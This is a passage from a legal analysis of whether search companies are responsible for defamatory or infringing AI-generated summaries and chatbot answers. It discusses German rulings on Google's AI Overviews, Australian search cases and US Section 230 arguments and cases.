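A writer can also change a claim while crediting it to someone else. Janet Malcolm's 1983 articles about the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson quoted him at length, but some of the quotations were not on the tapes of their interviews, which ran to more than 40 hours. Masson argued that any change beyond correcting grammar made a quotation false. Justice Kennedy, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), disagreed because reporters have to tidy up what people say. When a public figure sues for libel, even a deliberate alteration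 counts as a knowing falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning".

Kennedy then compared six passages with the tapes. In one, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better", whereas on tape he said he "just liked it". Kennedy found that difference immaterial but held that the other five passages could go to a jury. In one of those, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that he was like an "intellectual gigolo" to two senior colleagues. On tape he had said that they thought him a private asset but a public liability, and too junior to be seen with. The quotation implies that he sold himself, which is a different charge from being too junior.

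Justice White would have sent all six passages to a jury. He thought a reporter who knowingly puts invented words in quotation marks is knowingly stating a falsehood, and he complained that under Kennedy's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." Masson eventually lost. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but not recklessly made.

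Kennedy noted that even an exact quotation can distort a speaker's meaning if it is out of context. The Ninth Circuit considered such a quotation in *Price v. Stossel* (2010). The television network ABC introduced the preacher Frederick Price as boasting, then showed a clip of him saying "I live in a 25-room mansion" and listing a yacht, a jet, a helicopter and seven cars. In the full sermon, he was speaking as an imaginary rich man whose life was spiritually empty. The trial judge saw no falsehood because Price really was wealthy. Judge Schroeder held that the trial judge should instead have compared what the clip conveyed with what Price meant in the sermon, and that by this standard Price could probably prove the clip false. Every word and image in the clip was genuine, so the case is a direct counterexample to the idea that a publisher remains a conduit as long as the pieces it uses are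 genuine.

Paraphrases raise a further difficulty because readers expect some interpretation. Kennedy wrote that libel law treats falsity the same way whatever form a statement takes, so a paraphrase that materially changes the meaning is also false. But he left writers more latitude when they interpret an ambiguous source without quoting it. His example was a magazine that had summarized a government report on police brutality without saying that the facts came from allegations in a lawsuit. The court had reversed the libel judgment in that case because the report was unclear about how far it accepted the allegations.

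The invented text about Tarnwick Publishing Services lacks this ambiguity, because it attributes the accusation to two authors and includes the company's denial. A paraphrase that stated the accusation as fact would therefore change the text's meaning. Perplexity's misquotation of the union leader in Birmingham would probably pass Kennedy's test, because it kept her meaning. The test is reasonable for libel, which protects reputations, but White's objection is right when the question is who said what, because the test is too lenient for that.

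### Search suggestions in Germany and Hong Kong

According to LG München I, it was undisputed that Google's autocomplete offered the word "scam" to anyone who typed the shop's name, so the person who searched for the Munich publisher did not have to think of it. Autocomplete builds its suggestions largely from earlier searches. Courts outside the United States had already had to decide whether such a suggestion is a statement and, if so, whose.

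On 14 May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and by the company itself (case VI ZR 269/12). When users typed the founder's name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or the German word for "fraud". He denied any link to either. The lower court had found that the suggestions showed only what other people had searched for. The Federal Court held that users would expect a real connection between the name and the added word, so the suggestion amounted to a claim that such a connection existed.

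It also treated the suggestions as Google's own content. By LG München I's account, the court reasoned that Google did not passively make other people's information available, because its own program processed users' queries and formed the combinations. But the court limited Google's liability, holding that Google could be at fault only for failing to prevent the harm and generally had no duty to act until it learned of a possible violation. A statement can therefore be a company's own without making the company liable from the start. LG München I declined to apply the same limit to AI Overviews, partly because an overview gives an answer, while autocomplete only suggests a question.

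The weak point of the 2013 ruling is that a suggestion doesn't state how its words are related. A name followed by "fraud" could refer to a swindler, a victim or a lawyer who specializes in fraud, and the reader has to infer which. The Federal Court avoided this difficulty by attributing to Google only the claim that some connection existed.

In Hong Kong, Google suggested the names of triads, local criminal gangs, to people searching for Albert Yeung, who chaired an entertainment and property group. In *Yeung v. Google* (2014), Deputy Judge Marlene Ng refused to end his libel case at an early stage. She found a good arguable case that Google was a publisher rather than a passive facilitator, because it had designed the algorithms that gathered the material and recombined it into suggestions. The ruling was preliminary and did not establish that the suggestions were Google's own statements.

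### Images, snippets and links in Australia

Australian courts usually ask whether a company published a defamatory statement rather than whether the statement was its own. Under Australian law, anyone who intentionally takes part in communicating a defamatory statement is a publisher of it, even if the statement is someone else's.

Michael Trkulja, who was shot in a Melbourne restaurant in 2004, sued Google because its image search showed his picture among those of gangland figures. A jury awarded him A$200,000 in 2012. Justice Beach upheld the finding that Google was a publisher. He reasoned that nobody else had published the page of results and that Google's software had put it together as its programmers intended, rather like someone gluing words cut from a newspaper onto a sheet of paper. Of the Australian rulings, this comes closest to holding that an arrangement of other people's material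 was Google's own.

Trkulja sued again over image results and search suggestions that connected his name with crime. An appeals court in Victoria dismissed the claim as hopeless, partly because the pictures also included people who were obviously not Melbourne criminals. In *Trkulja v Google* (2018), Australia's highest court, the High Court, reversed that decision. It held that at least some of the results could suggest to an ordinary user that he had links to the underworld. It also thought there was a strong argument that Google had published the results, but left that question for trial.

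Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, complained about Google search results that quoted and linked to posts accusing her of stalking psychics. In *Google v Duffy* (2017), South Australia's appeals court upheld her award of A$100,000. It regarded Google as a secondary publisher of both the linked pages and the snippets, which are short extracts from those pages. The people who had posted the accusation were still its authors. Google was liable because it had helped to spread the posts and had not removed the results within a reasonable time after Duffy complained.

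The High Court took a narrower view of links in *Google v Defteros* (2022). George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, sued Google over a newspaper article that appeared in its results as a title, a snippet and a link. He did not complain about the wording of the result. The court held, by five votes to two, that Google had not published the article, because the link only helped users to find it. This undermines the part of the Duffy ruling about linked pages but not the part about snippets, since a snippet displays the accusation on Google's own page.

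### Whose implication it is

Selecting and arranging genuine pieces can therefore make a new claim, but some false impressions come from the reader. The cases suggest that one way to tell the difference is to put back what the arranger left out. If the missing text would have dispelled the impression, as mentioning the neighbours would have in Memphis and the rest of the sermon would have for Price, the arranger made the implication. If readers of the full sources would have drawn the same conclusion, it comes from the sources or from the readers' own assumptions.

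Another is to look for anything in the arrangement that makes sense only if the implied claim is true. The word "one" in the advertisement about Moore and the union's description of Fells's departure as a culmination are examples. Similarly, if an answer headed "Complaints about Tarnwick Press" quotes the accusation against Tarnwick Publishing Services, the heading implies that the two firms are the same, although both firms' names are correct in the quotations.

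It also matters whether the audience can see why the pieces are together. Price had a second complaint against ABC, about a watchdog's list of "bad guys" that included his ministry. He lost on that point partly because the programme had explained that ministries were listed for refusing to disclose their finances, so viewers could decide for themselves how bad that was. A telephone directory that lists a locksmith next to a convicted burglar implies nothing about the locksmith, because everyone knows the entries are alphabetical. People who ask a search engine about the locksmith and get a passage about the burglar have no such explanation, so they will reasonably assume that the passage has something to do with the locksmith.

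## How have German courts decided whether an AI summary is the search company's own statement?

German courts ruled on AI-generated text at least six times between September 2025 and October 2026. On 28 May 2026, LG München I held Google liable for AI Overviews that tied two publishing companies to fraud. But on 1 June, LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin regional court, refused to hold Google liable for summaries that listed imitations of branded perfumes. Both courts relied on rules that judges had developed for links, users' posts and online marketplaces.

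### Adopting other people's content

Under German civil law, the victim of an infringement can seek an injunction against the infringer even if the infringer was not at fault. A direct infringer caused the violation by its own act, while an indirect infringer willingly contributed to someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect infringers. They have to act only after a specific complaint alerts them to a violation that is obvious at first glance. Few false accusations meet that standard, because a search company can seldom tell from a complaint whether, for example, a firm really cheated its customers.

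A company loses this protection if it adopts other people's content as its own, which German lawyers call *Zu-Eigen-Machen*. Under the Federal Court's test, which LG München I quotes in paragraph 31, a company does this if it visibly takes responsibility for the content that appears on its website. Judges assess this from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user who considers all the circumstances, and they should be cautious about finding that a company has adopted the content.

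A company that adopts a claim is much like Goffman's principal, the party committed to what the words say, whether or not it wrote them. For example, a recipe site may adopt all of its users' recipes by checking them and publishing them under its own logo. The adoption test therefore suits claims that somebody else made first. It doesn't fit a claim that the company's own system invented, because there is nobody to adopt it from.

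### The active-role test

The EU hosting exemption has its own neutrality test, which the EU's Court of Justice set out in *Google France* (2010), a case about paid ads shown when people searched for a rival's trademark. The exemption covers a service whose conduct is "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knows nor controls what it stores. A service loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it that knowledge or control. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court's examples of an active role were improving the presentation of sellers' offers and promoting them.

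A service can use software to process users' material extensively without taking an active role in this sense. In 2021 the court held that YouTube does not know about particular illegal videos merely because it automatically indexes and recommends videos. But according to the preamble to the Digital Services Act, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service itself.

Whether a company has adopted a claim depends on whether it appears to vouch for it, while the active-role test depends on what the company does with the material. A company whose summarizer attributed every sentence to a named website might avoid adopting the claims but still play an active role, because its system chose and worded them.

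### The first rulings, in Frankfurt and Hamburg

On 10 September 2025, the Frankfurt regional court ruled in a lawsuit over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*, a group of plastic surgeons objected to a sentence that described surgeons as cutting through the internal part of the penis and shifting it outwards. In fact, they cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. The group argued that the sentence would frighten off patients, and sued under the ban on abusing a dominant market position.

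The surgeons lost because the court read the overview as a whole. The bullet points that followed explained that the operation loosens the ligaments, so anyone who read on would understand what happens. In *Price v. Stossel*, by contrast, viewers did not see the sermon containing the context that would have corrected the television clip.

The Frankfurt judges nevertheless rejected Google's argument that an overview is only third-party information. They called it a self-generated "conglomerate" that Google produces with techniques attributable to the company, and they doubted Google's claim that it had no influence over the output. They added that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. These views did not affect the outcome. The same judges classed overviews as search results under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. They evidently saw no contradiction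 between calling a text a search result and holding the search company responsible for it.

Thirteen days later, LG Hamburg (2025) issued an order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions publicly from its own account on the social network X. In August, Grok had posted a list of German organizations that supposedly depended on state funding. heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies the applicant as the campaign group Campact, which was on the list and denied receiving any such money. xAI had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on this point, so the court treated the claim as false.

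LG Hamburg held xAI responsible in three short paragraphs, and it made no difference that an AI system had written the post. The judges reasoned that users would give the post particular weight as fact because Grok describes its statements as based on facts. They held that xAI had "at any rate" adopted the posts by presenting them on the account. The post named a television news programme and parliamentary reports as its sources, but the judges did not examine whether those sources contained the claim. If they did, xAI had adopted someone else's mistake; otherwise it is hard to say whose claim xAI adopted, since a chatbot is not a legal person.

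### Munich

The Munich publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had already produced another overview much like the first two. In court, Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information and had to act only on obvious violations.

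LG München I rejected this for two kinds of reason, the first of which concerned who had made the statement. The overviews summarized and evaluated the search results in their own words and under their own headings, including a list of the supposed scam's features and advice on what customers should do (paragraph 34). The judges also attributed the output to Google because Google had introduced the AI and nobody else could influence its algorithms. They added that the overviews "above all" contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages (paragraph 35). The first page listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the judges doubted that an ordinary search for the publisher would have shown it.

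The argument about control would also make Google directly responsible for ordinary links, because Google designs the algorithms that rank them, yet the Federal Court treats it as an indirect infringer for those. New wording doesn't settle the question either, because a paraphrase can accurately convey what its source says. The argument in paragraph 35 is much stronger. If no linked page connects the publisher with the disreputable companies, Google cannot attribute that claim to anyone else.

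The second kind of reason was about whether direct liability would be fair. The Federal Court had not required search engines to check pages in advance, because they have no contact with the people who write the pages and cannot investigate whether each accusation is true. The Munich judges replied that Google could at least compare an overview with the pages underneath it (paragraph 39). Agnoli and colleagues found that automated checks like this make mistakes, but the publishers' case was easy because the first page listed did not mention the publishers.

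The Federal Court had also reasoned that nobody could find their way around the internet without search engines. The Munich judges held that this reasoning does not apply to overviews, because the links already make the mass of data usable (paragraph 40). They also held that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims would often have no remedy, since they cannot sue the owners of the linked pages over a claim those pages never made (paragraph 46). This argument is persuasive for invented claims but weaker when an overview accurately repeats a libel, because the victim can then sue whoever wrote the libel.

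Google also argued that the links show users where the information comes from, and that users know they should not trust AI blindly. In paragraph 43, the judges compared the overviews to newspaper front pages. German courts hold a newspaper liable for a front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overviews were just as complete and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

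For these reasons the court treated Google as a direct infringer and denied it the hosting exemption (paragraph 47). In one clause, it said that Google was not acting only as a host, but it did not work through the active-role test. There was a simpler ground for denying the exemption, because it protects a service that stores information its users have provided, and no user had provided the false connection. The exemption also mattered less than it would in a suit for damages, because the publishers wanted an injunction, which the exemption does not rule out.

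### How far the Munich ruling goes

The overviews included claims that the publishers could not be reached by telephone and ignored letters. Google submitted customer reviews that complained about poor customer service and paid subscriptions that never arrived. LG München I accepted that such claims might come from individual reviews, but held that Google had adopted them by composing its own statements from them, in wording that the reviews did not contain (paragraph 81). Google then had to show that the claims were true, and anonymous reviews were not enough.

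The ruling therefore reaches beyond invented claims. Under the American material contribution test, a service that restates a customer's false accusation in new words would probably keep its immunity. The Munich court treated the rewording as enough for adoption, which is hard to reconcile with the Federal Court's advice to be cautious. The judges could have given the better reason that a summary can turn one person's experience into a general claim that no reviewer made. A reviewer who writes "nobody answered when I called" reports one experience, whereas "the company cannot be reached by telephone" describes how the company generally behaves. Peters and Chin-Yee found this kind of overgeneralization in summaries of medical research.

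The ruling is more limited in other respects. The judges thought a company might have to check an overview only after someone complains about it, but they left the question open because the publishers had complained (paragraph 45). They did decide that the duty to check covers more than obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the finding about whose statement the overview was.

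The publishers also lost on two points. One overview linked them to a debt collection firm, but that alone did not seriously harm their reputation, so they had to prove the link false and had not done so. They also wanted to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. Neither overview contained that statement, and the judges considered it at most a conclusion that readers might draw themselves. Under German law, a publisher is liable for an unstated claim only if it is a factual claim that readers cannot avoid drawing from the text (paragraph 91). This standard is harder for plaintiffs to meet than California's rule on implied claims.

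By the time of the hearing, Google's overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still issued the injunction, because Google had not formally promised to stop and its algorithms might produce the old text again (paragraph 83). A newspaper that deletes a sentence from its website can be fairly sure it will stay deleted, but Google generates a new overview for each search.

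In considering free speech, the judges treated the charge of dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. But they gave little weight to Google's interest in expressing it, because an algorithm had produced it and it was not anybody's conviction (paragraph 63). Google was therefore responsible for an opinion that, by the court's account, nobody at Google held. This is consistent if responsibility depends on publishing a statement and the special protection of opinions depends on someone holding them.

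### Berlin

The Berlin case concerned imitation perfumes, sold in Germany as "scent twins". A perfume group searched for scent twins of its own brands using Google's search engine and AI Mode, a feature that lets users put questions to the AI. The answers listed suppliers and linked to their shops, and some appeared below a row of sponsored products. The group sued for trademark infringement and unfair competition, arguing that Google had created new content or had at least adopted the suppliers' claims. It also argued that Google played an active role by training the AI, choosing which pages to index, and placing the answers above the ordinary results with advertisements beside them.

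A company infringes an EU trademark only if the company itself uses the mark. LG Berlin II took its test for such use from the EU's Court of Justice. The company must act and have some control over the use, and the mark must be part of its own commercial communication (paragraphs 37 and 38). An online marketplace may meet the test if users could think that it sells an outside trader's goods in its own name. In *Google France*, Google sold trademarks as advertising keywords but did not meet the test, because it only created the technical conditions for its customers to use them.

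The Berlin judges held that the summaries did not meet it either. In their view, a reasonably attentive user recognizes that Google has merely created "a new search result format", in which AI summarizes the results (paragraph 42). They thought such a user does not expect Google to create content of its own, even if the AI does not expressly refer to its sources. They also held that Google did not steer the answers. The content depended entirely on which information published by others matched the query according to the patterns the AI had recognized, and Google had no influence on the choice of sources (paragraph 43). The unfair competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine are not competitors.

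Read literally, paragraph 43 is wrong about how these systems work. Google's software selects the pages, and they are not always the top ordinary search results. The judges may have meant something narrower, since they added that nothing suggested Google preferred its advertisers' websites. Whether Google does so is a sensible question in a trademark case, but even if it doesn't, its answer can include material that does not come from third parties, as the overviews in Munich did.

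### Whether the two rulings conflict

The table sets the two judgments side by side, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| Point | LG München I | LG Berlin II |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Did Google make or adopt damaging statements about the publishers? (31) | Did Google use the trademarks in its own commercial communication? (36–38) |
| Claims missing from the linked pages | Yes (35) | None at issue |
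| What users understand | A complete answer that they have no reason to check (43) | A summary of search results, not Google's own content (42) |
| Who determines the content | Google, through its algorithms (34) | Third parties, through what they publish (43) |
| Did Google adopt the content? | Yes (81) | No (41) |
| Google's response to complaints | Inadequate (45) | Not at issue (33) |

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's analysis, argues that the rulings need not contradict each other. In the firm's view, both courts asked whether the output still looked like a search result or had become an independent statement, and the Munich overviews went further beyond their sources. The firm adds that each statement in the Berlin summaries had a supporting link. The Berlin judgment mentions numerous links but no check of individual statements. Grünecker, by contrast, thinks the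 courts took markedly different views of the search company's role.

The outcomes are compatible. A newspaper article that recommends cheap imitations of a famous perfume is the newspaper's own statement, but no reader would think that the newspaper sells perfume, so the newspaper does not use the trademark to promote its own goods. The Berlin judges could have dismissed the case on that ground and left open whose statement the summary was. If the Munich publishers had sued for trademark infringement over the use of their name, they would probably have lost.

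But the Berlin judges went further, and their reasoning conflicts with Munich's on two points, one of which is what users understand. Both courts relied on a hypothetical reasonable user, and neither cited evidence about real users. Even if the Berlin judges are right that users see the text as a summary of other people's pages, users may not hold only those people responsible for it. Someone who reads a newspaper report of a trial knows that the reporter did not write the judgment, but still relies on the reporter to describe it correctly. If the reporter writes that the judge convicted a man who was acquitted, the mistake is the newspaper's. The Berlin reasoning therefore works best for faithful summaries.

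The courts also disagree about control, partly because they apply the word to different things. The Munich judges stressed that Google controls the system that writes the answers, the Berlin judges stressed that website owners supply much of the material for any particular answer, and both are true. The Berlin judges relied on *Google France*, though it supports them less than it seems to. The EU's Court of Justice held in that case that Google did not use its advertisers' trademarks, but it treated any part Google had played in drafting the advertisements as relevant to the hosting exemption. A company can therefore escape trademark liability and still play too active a role to qualify for the exemption. The Berlin court did not need to consider the exemption, because it found no infringement.

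Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that Munich's could make companies suppress too much. It also points out that a new EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content does not treat AI providers as having written everything their models produce. That is weak support, because a transparency code can be drafted without deciding who is liable for libel. The warning about suppression is stronger. If Google only had to remove claims that the linked pages do not support, it could keep accurate summaries of criticism. But the Munich judges also required Google to show that the customers' complaints were true, so the safest course for a search company would be to leave such complaints out.

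### Later rulings and appeals

Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The case cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice in its present form, because the judgment was an interim injunction and such cases end at the higher regional courts under German procedure. The same is true of the interim cases in Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg.

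Vetrugno reports that on 12 May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm found similar responsibility for AI output under unfair competition law and gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court. He sees the rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich as converging, although they rest on different statutes. His argument would be more convincing if it dealt with the Berlin ruling, in which the court rejected the idea that Google had adopted its AI's answers.

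The regional court in Aachen has since issued an injunction over Google's AI Mode. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes how a colleague of a former chief physician searched for the physician's name and the German word for a suspension from work. The answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor. The physician wrote to Google the same day, 28 August 2026, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September was also unsuccessful. Pfitzer reports that the court held Google responsible as a *Störer*, a term that covers both direct and indirect infringers. The system had merged two people, much as the overviews in the Munich case had merged two businesses.

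The first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice concerns the rights of press publishers. According to dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar concluded that answers from Google's Gemini can infringe those rights. His opinion advises the judges but does not bind them. The press publisher in this case complains that an answer contains too much of its material, whereas the Munich publishers complained of claims that no linked page had made.

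## Does American law treat generated text as the company's own?

The Munich and Berlin judges could ask directly whether an overview was Google's own statement. American courts usually reach that question through Section 230, because a service has no immunity for information it created or helped to develop. No US appellate court appears to have decided whether the statute protects generated text. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still called this a question of first impression in August. The arguments so far come mostly from scholars, one of the statute's drafters and a few trial courts.

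### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, then at the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, argued early for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). To decide whether a defendant is immune, courts ask whether it is an interactive computer service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether someone else created the content. Miers thought only the last question was seriously in dispute for ChatGPT.

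Miers started with search engines. Google had kept its immunity for the preview in *O'Kroley*. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a federal court in New Jersey extended the immunity to search suggestions that put a man's name next to the word "criminal", reasoning that such suggestions show only that other websites and users have connected the two. Germany's Federal Court had treated similar suggestions as Google's own content a year earlier. Miers argued that ChatGPT does much the same thing as search engines on a larger scale, since it continues a text plausibly, based on what other people have written, and produces nothing until a user asks. She compared it to the open comments box on Roommates.com, because OpenAI does not encourage anyone to ask for unlawful answers.

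Miers also warned that without immunity, developers would have to guard against every harmful question anyone might ask, and people could bait a chatbot into libelling them and then sue. Miers added that small developers would be the least able to afford the lawsuits.

The comparison with the comments box is weak because Roommates.com published what its subscribers typed into the box, whereas ChatGPT publishes text its users did not type. Miers wrote in the comments below her article that the remixing argument was not the strongest. She preferred to argue that the user creates the content by writing the question. But someone who asks "Is Tarnwick Press a scam?" has not claimed that the firm trades under another company's name.

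Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her mind. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes her calling chatbots "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions. She now regards the companies as at least partial creators of the output, which puts them outside Section 230. She wants Congress to write a new immunity for generative AI.

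Crowell & Moring's note makes a more modest argument, based on an old analogy in which the owner of a pipe is not responsible for the quality of the water other people send through it. A service may therefore keep its immunity when it uses AI to sort or deliver its users' posts, but may lose it if the AI adds content of its own. The firm advises clients to separate hosting from generation, label generated text, and keep records showing that the output derives from what users wrote.

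The note supports the analogy with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for recommending ISIS's posts. But that case was about aiding terrorism, and McCarty Carino (2023) points out in *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* that the court did not really get a chance to interpret Section 230. The pipe argument also gives little protection to AI Overviews. Crowell & Moring's own examples of features that may fall outside the immunity include summaries of user reviews and chatbots that combine users' data into a conclusion.

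A better argument for protecting summaries is that the statute's definition of the services it protects includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". To digest a text can mean to summarize it, so Congress arguably expected in 1996 that some protected software would summarize. However, the definition only determines who is eligible for the immunity. The information must still come from someone else, so this argument helps a company whose summary is faithful but not one whose summary contains a new claim.

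### The case against immunity

Justice Gorsuch used the same words in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. Henderson and colleagues quote him as saying that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics today". He said this would be content "that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that the statute does not protect it.

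The remark is weaker evidence than it may seem. Gorsuch followed it with "let's assume that's right" and used the assumption to reach a question about YouTube. The court then sent the case back without interpreting Section 230. He was also talking about poems and polemics, which he contrasted with digesting, so if anything the remark suggests that digesting is protected.

The law professor Eugene Volokh made the fullest argument against Section 230 immunity in a 2023 article, "Large Libel Models?", which he serialized in posts such as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. In his view, a libel suit over a chatbot's invention treats the company as the publisher of information it provided itself. The company is not excused because the model learned its words from other people, since everyone learns words that way. A person who copied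 each word of a defamatory post from a different web page would still be responsible for the post. By the same reasoning, a company materially contributes to a libel if its program produces an accusation from text that contains none.

Volokh adds two reasons why this is fair. First, readers recognize a blogger's accusation as the blogger's, even if they find it through Google, but they associate a chatbot's accusation with the program and may trust it more. Second, the original writer normally remains liable under Section 230, so the victim has someone to sue, at least in theory. If a system invented the accusation, immunity for the company would leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Munich court later made much the same point about claims that appear in none of the linked pages.

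In a footnote, Volokh allows that a program may still be immune if it accurately restates or summarizes existing material, even in new words, so his argument is about novel claims. He takes this distinction between repackaging and new content from another law professor, Derek Bambauer.

Miers's article was a reply to Matt Perault, who had argued in Lawfare that courts would probably find language models to be information content providers. Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, both agreed with Perault, according to Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. McCarty Carino asked Cox about a false report that a law professor had sexually harassed a student, for which ChatGPT had cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Cox replied that Section 230 clearly would not protect it, and said that when ChatGPT makes things up, there is "no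 question that the computer is creating some original content".

Courts interpret the text Congress passed, so what two of its members said 27 years later carries limited weight. Cox, like Volokh, was also discussing inventions. But he did say, "People in the end are going to be responsible, not algorithms," which answers one possible defence. Brown asks whether a chatbot could itself count as the other "information content provider", which would leave the company immune. The statute defines such a provider as a "person or entity", and it would be strange to put software in that category when no one can sue it.

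### Four designs

Henderson and colleagues think the answer depends on how a system works. They begin with what they call a baseline model, which developers train to predict the next word in a huge, lightly filtered collection of text. If someone asks it what a person was accused of, it will tend to produce an accusation, because that is the most likely text to come next. Henderson and colleagues expect that such a model would often get no immunity, since it generates new content. But it may also repeat a passage from its training data word for word, especially one that appeared there many times, or reuse text from the user's prompt. The company then has a better claim to immunity, because somebody else supplied the words.

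A system that only quotes has the best chance of protection, because it resembles the search previews that courts have already protected. But Henderson and colleagues think a court might hesitate over an example from 2021. Someone asked Google what to do when a person has a seizure, and the answer box above the results showed instructions from a medical website's list of things *not* to do. Google had copied the instructions accurately but reversed their meaning, much like the site in Kozinski's example that deletes the word "not".

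Retrieval-augmented generation falls between these two, because it draws on other people's pages but can also produce novel claims. Henderson and colleagues suggest that linking to those pages may even make the company's position worse, because an invented claim then seems to come from an authority. They expect courts to face the complicated task of working out how much of the text came from third parties and how much the AI generated by combining sources.

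That inquiry is easier if the court considers one claim at a time, as the material contribution test requires. In the Tarnwick example, the opening date and the late delivery in the combined answer came from the retrieved texts, so the company would probably be immune for those. It would not be immune for the claim that the two firms are the same, even if the rest came from other people.

The last design adds human feedback. Companies hire people to write example answers and rate the system's output, then train the system further on both. Henderson and colleagues argue that answers written by paid contractors make the output look more like the company's own speech, but ratings from ordinary users do not. A company could therefore lose some of its immunity by making its system safer, which might discourage it from doing so.

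This is the least convincing part of their analysis. A contractor who wrote a sample answer about baking bread contributed nothing to a false statement about a locksmith. Under the material contribution test, training should count only if it helped make the output unlawful. It might have done so if raters rewarded confident answers, as Peters and Chin-Yee suspect they do, and the model learned to state allegations as facts. A plaintiff would find this hard to prove about a single sentence.

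### Advertisements that Meta's tools reworked

The first rulings came from a federal trial court in northern California and concerned advertisements. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. According to a later ruling quoted in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* on Eric Goldman's blog, the court accepted that Meta could lose its immunity by optimizing an advertisement's appearance to attract more engagement. The court was ruling only on Forrest's allegations and did not find that Meta had done this.

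In the later ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, Judge Seeborg held on 24 March 2026 that Section 230 did not bar the case at that stage. The plaintiffs had responded to advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and been drawn into a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which swindlers talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings to the people they persuaded to buy. They alleged that the swindlers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to go with an advertiser's message. Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools would not have come up with the wording without the swindlers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

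Seeborg had to take the allegations as true, and he treated whether Meta's contribution was material as a factual dispute. He therefore did not find that the tool had written any of the advertisements the plaintiffs saw. He also set no general rule, remarking that what it means to "create" or "develop" content online is "not self-evident".

Goldman's blog suggests one broad reading, under which Section 230 covers a model's output only if it repeats someone else's material verbatim. The facts alleged in *Bouck* did not require a rule that broad. Under the material contribution test, Meta would probably keep its immunity if the tool only rephrased a scammer's promise of huge weekly returns, but not if it made up a figure or a satisfied customer. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had generated some of the false statements that deceived them, which is closer to the second case. But Seeborg's remark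 about language would cover both cases, which brings it close to Gould's view that changing information is enough to develop it.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. Those plaintiffs had alleged that Meta's algorithms promoted the fraudulent advertisements, not that its tools had helped write them. Seeborg held that the scammers alone had decided to make the false claims and that Meta's promotion tools were neutral.

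Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* without a trial on 11 June 2026 under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many state-law suits over false statements in connection with buying or selling securities. Meta had used the plaintiffs' successful argument against them. It argued that if its tools had written the false statements, then the plaintiffs were suing Meta for inducing them to buy shares through its own false statements, which is a matter for federal securities law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July. Other trial judges may still find the March ruling a persuasive precedent, but nobody established who had written the advertisements.

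In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the same federal trial court held that the social network X did not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate content. According to Crowell & Moring, the court found no authority for excluding platforms that use AI from Section 230. The ruling is consistent with *Bouck* because moderation software decides whether a user's post stays up but doesn't write anything the post's readers see.

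### Starbuck v. Google

The most detailed American opinion in a libel case against Google over its AI's output is the Delaware Superior Court's decision in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, first complained to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard (later merged into Gemini) had linked him to a white supremacist. He wrote to the company twice more in summer 2025 and sued in October. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. He says the AI invented both the statements and the sources it gave for them, and Google does not contend that the statements are true.

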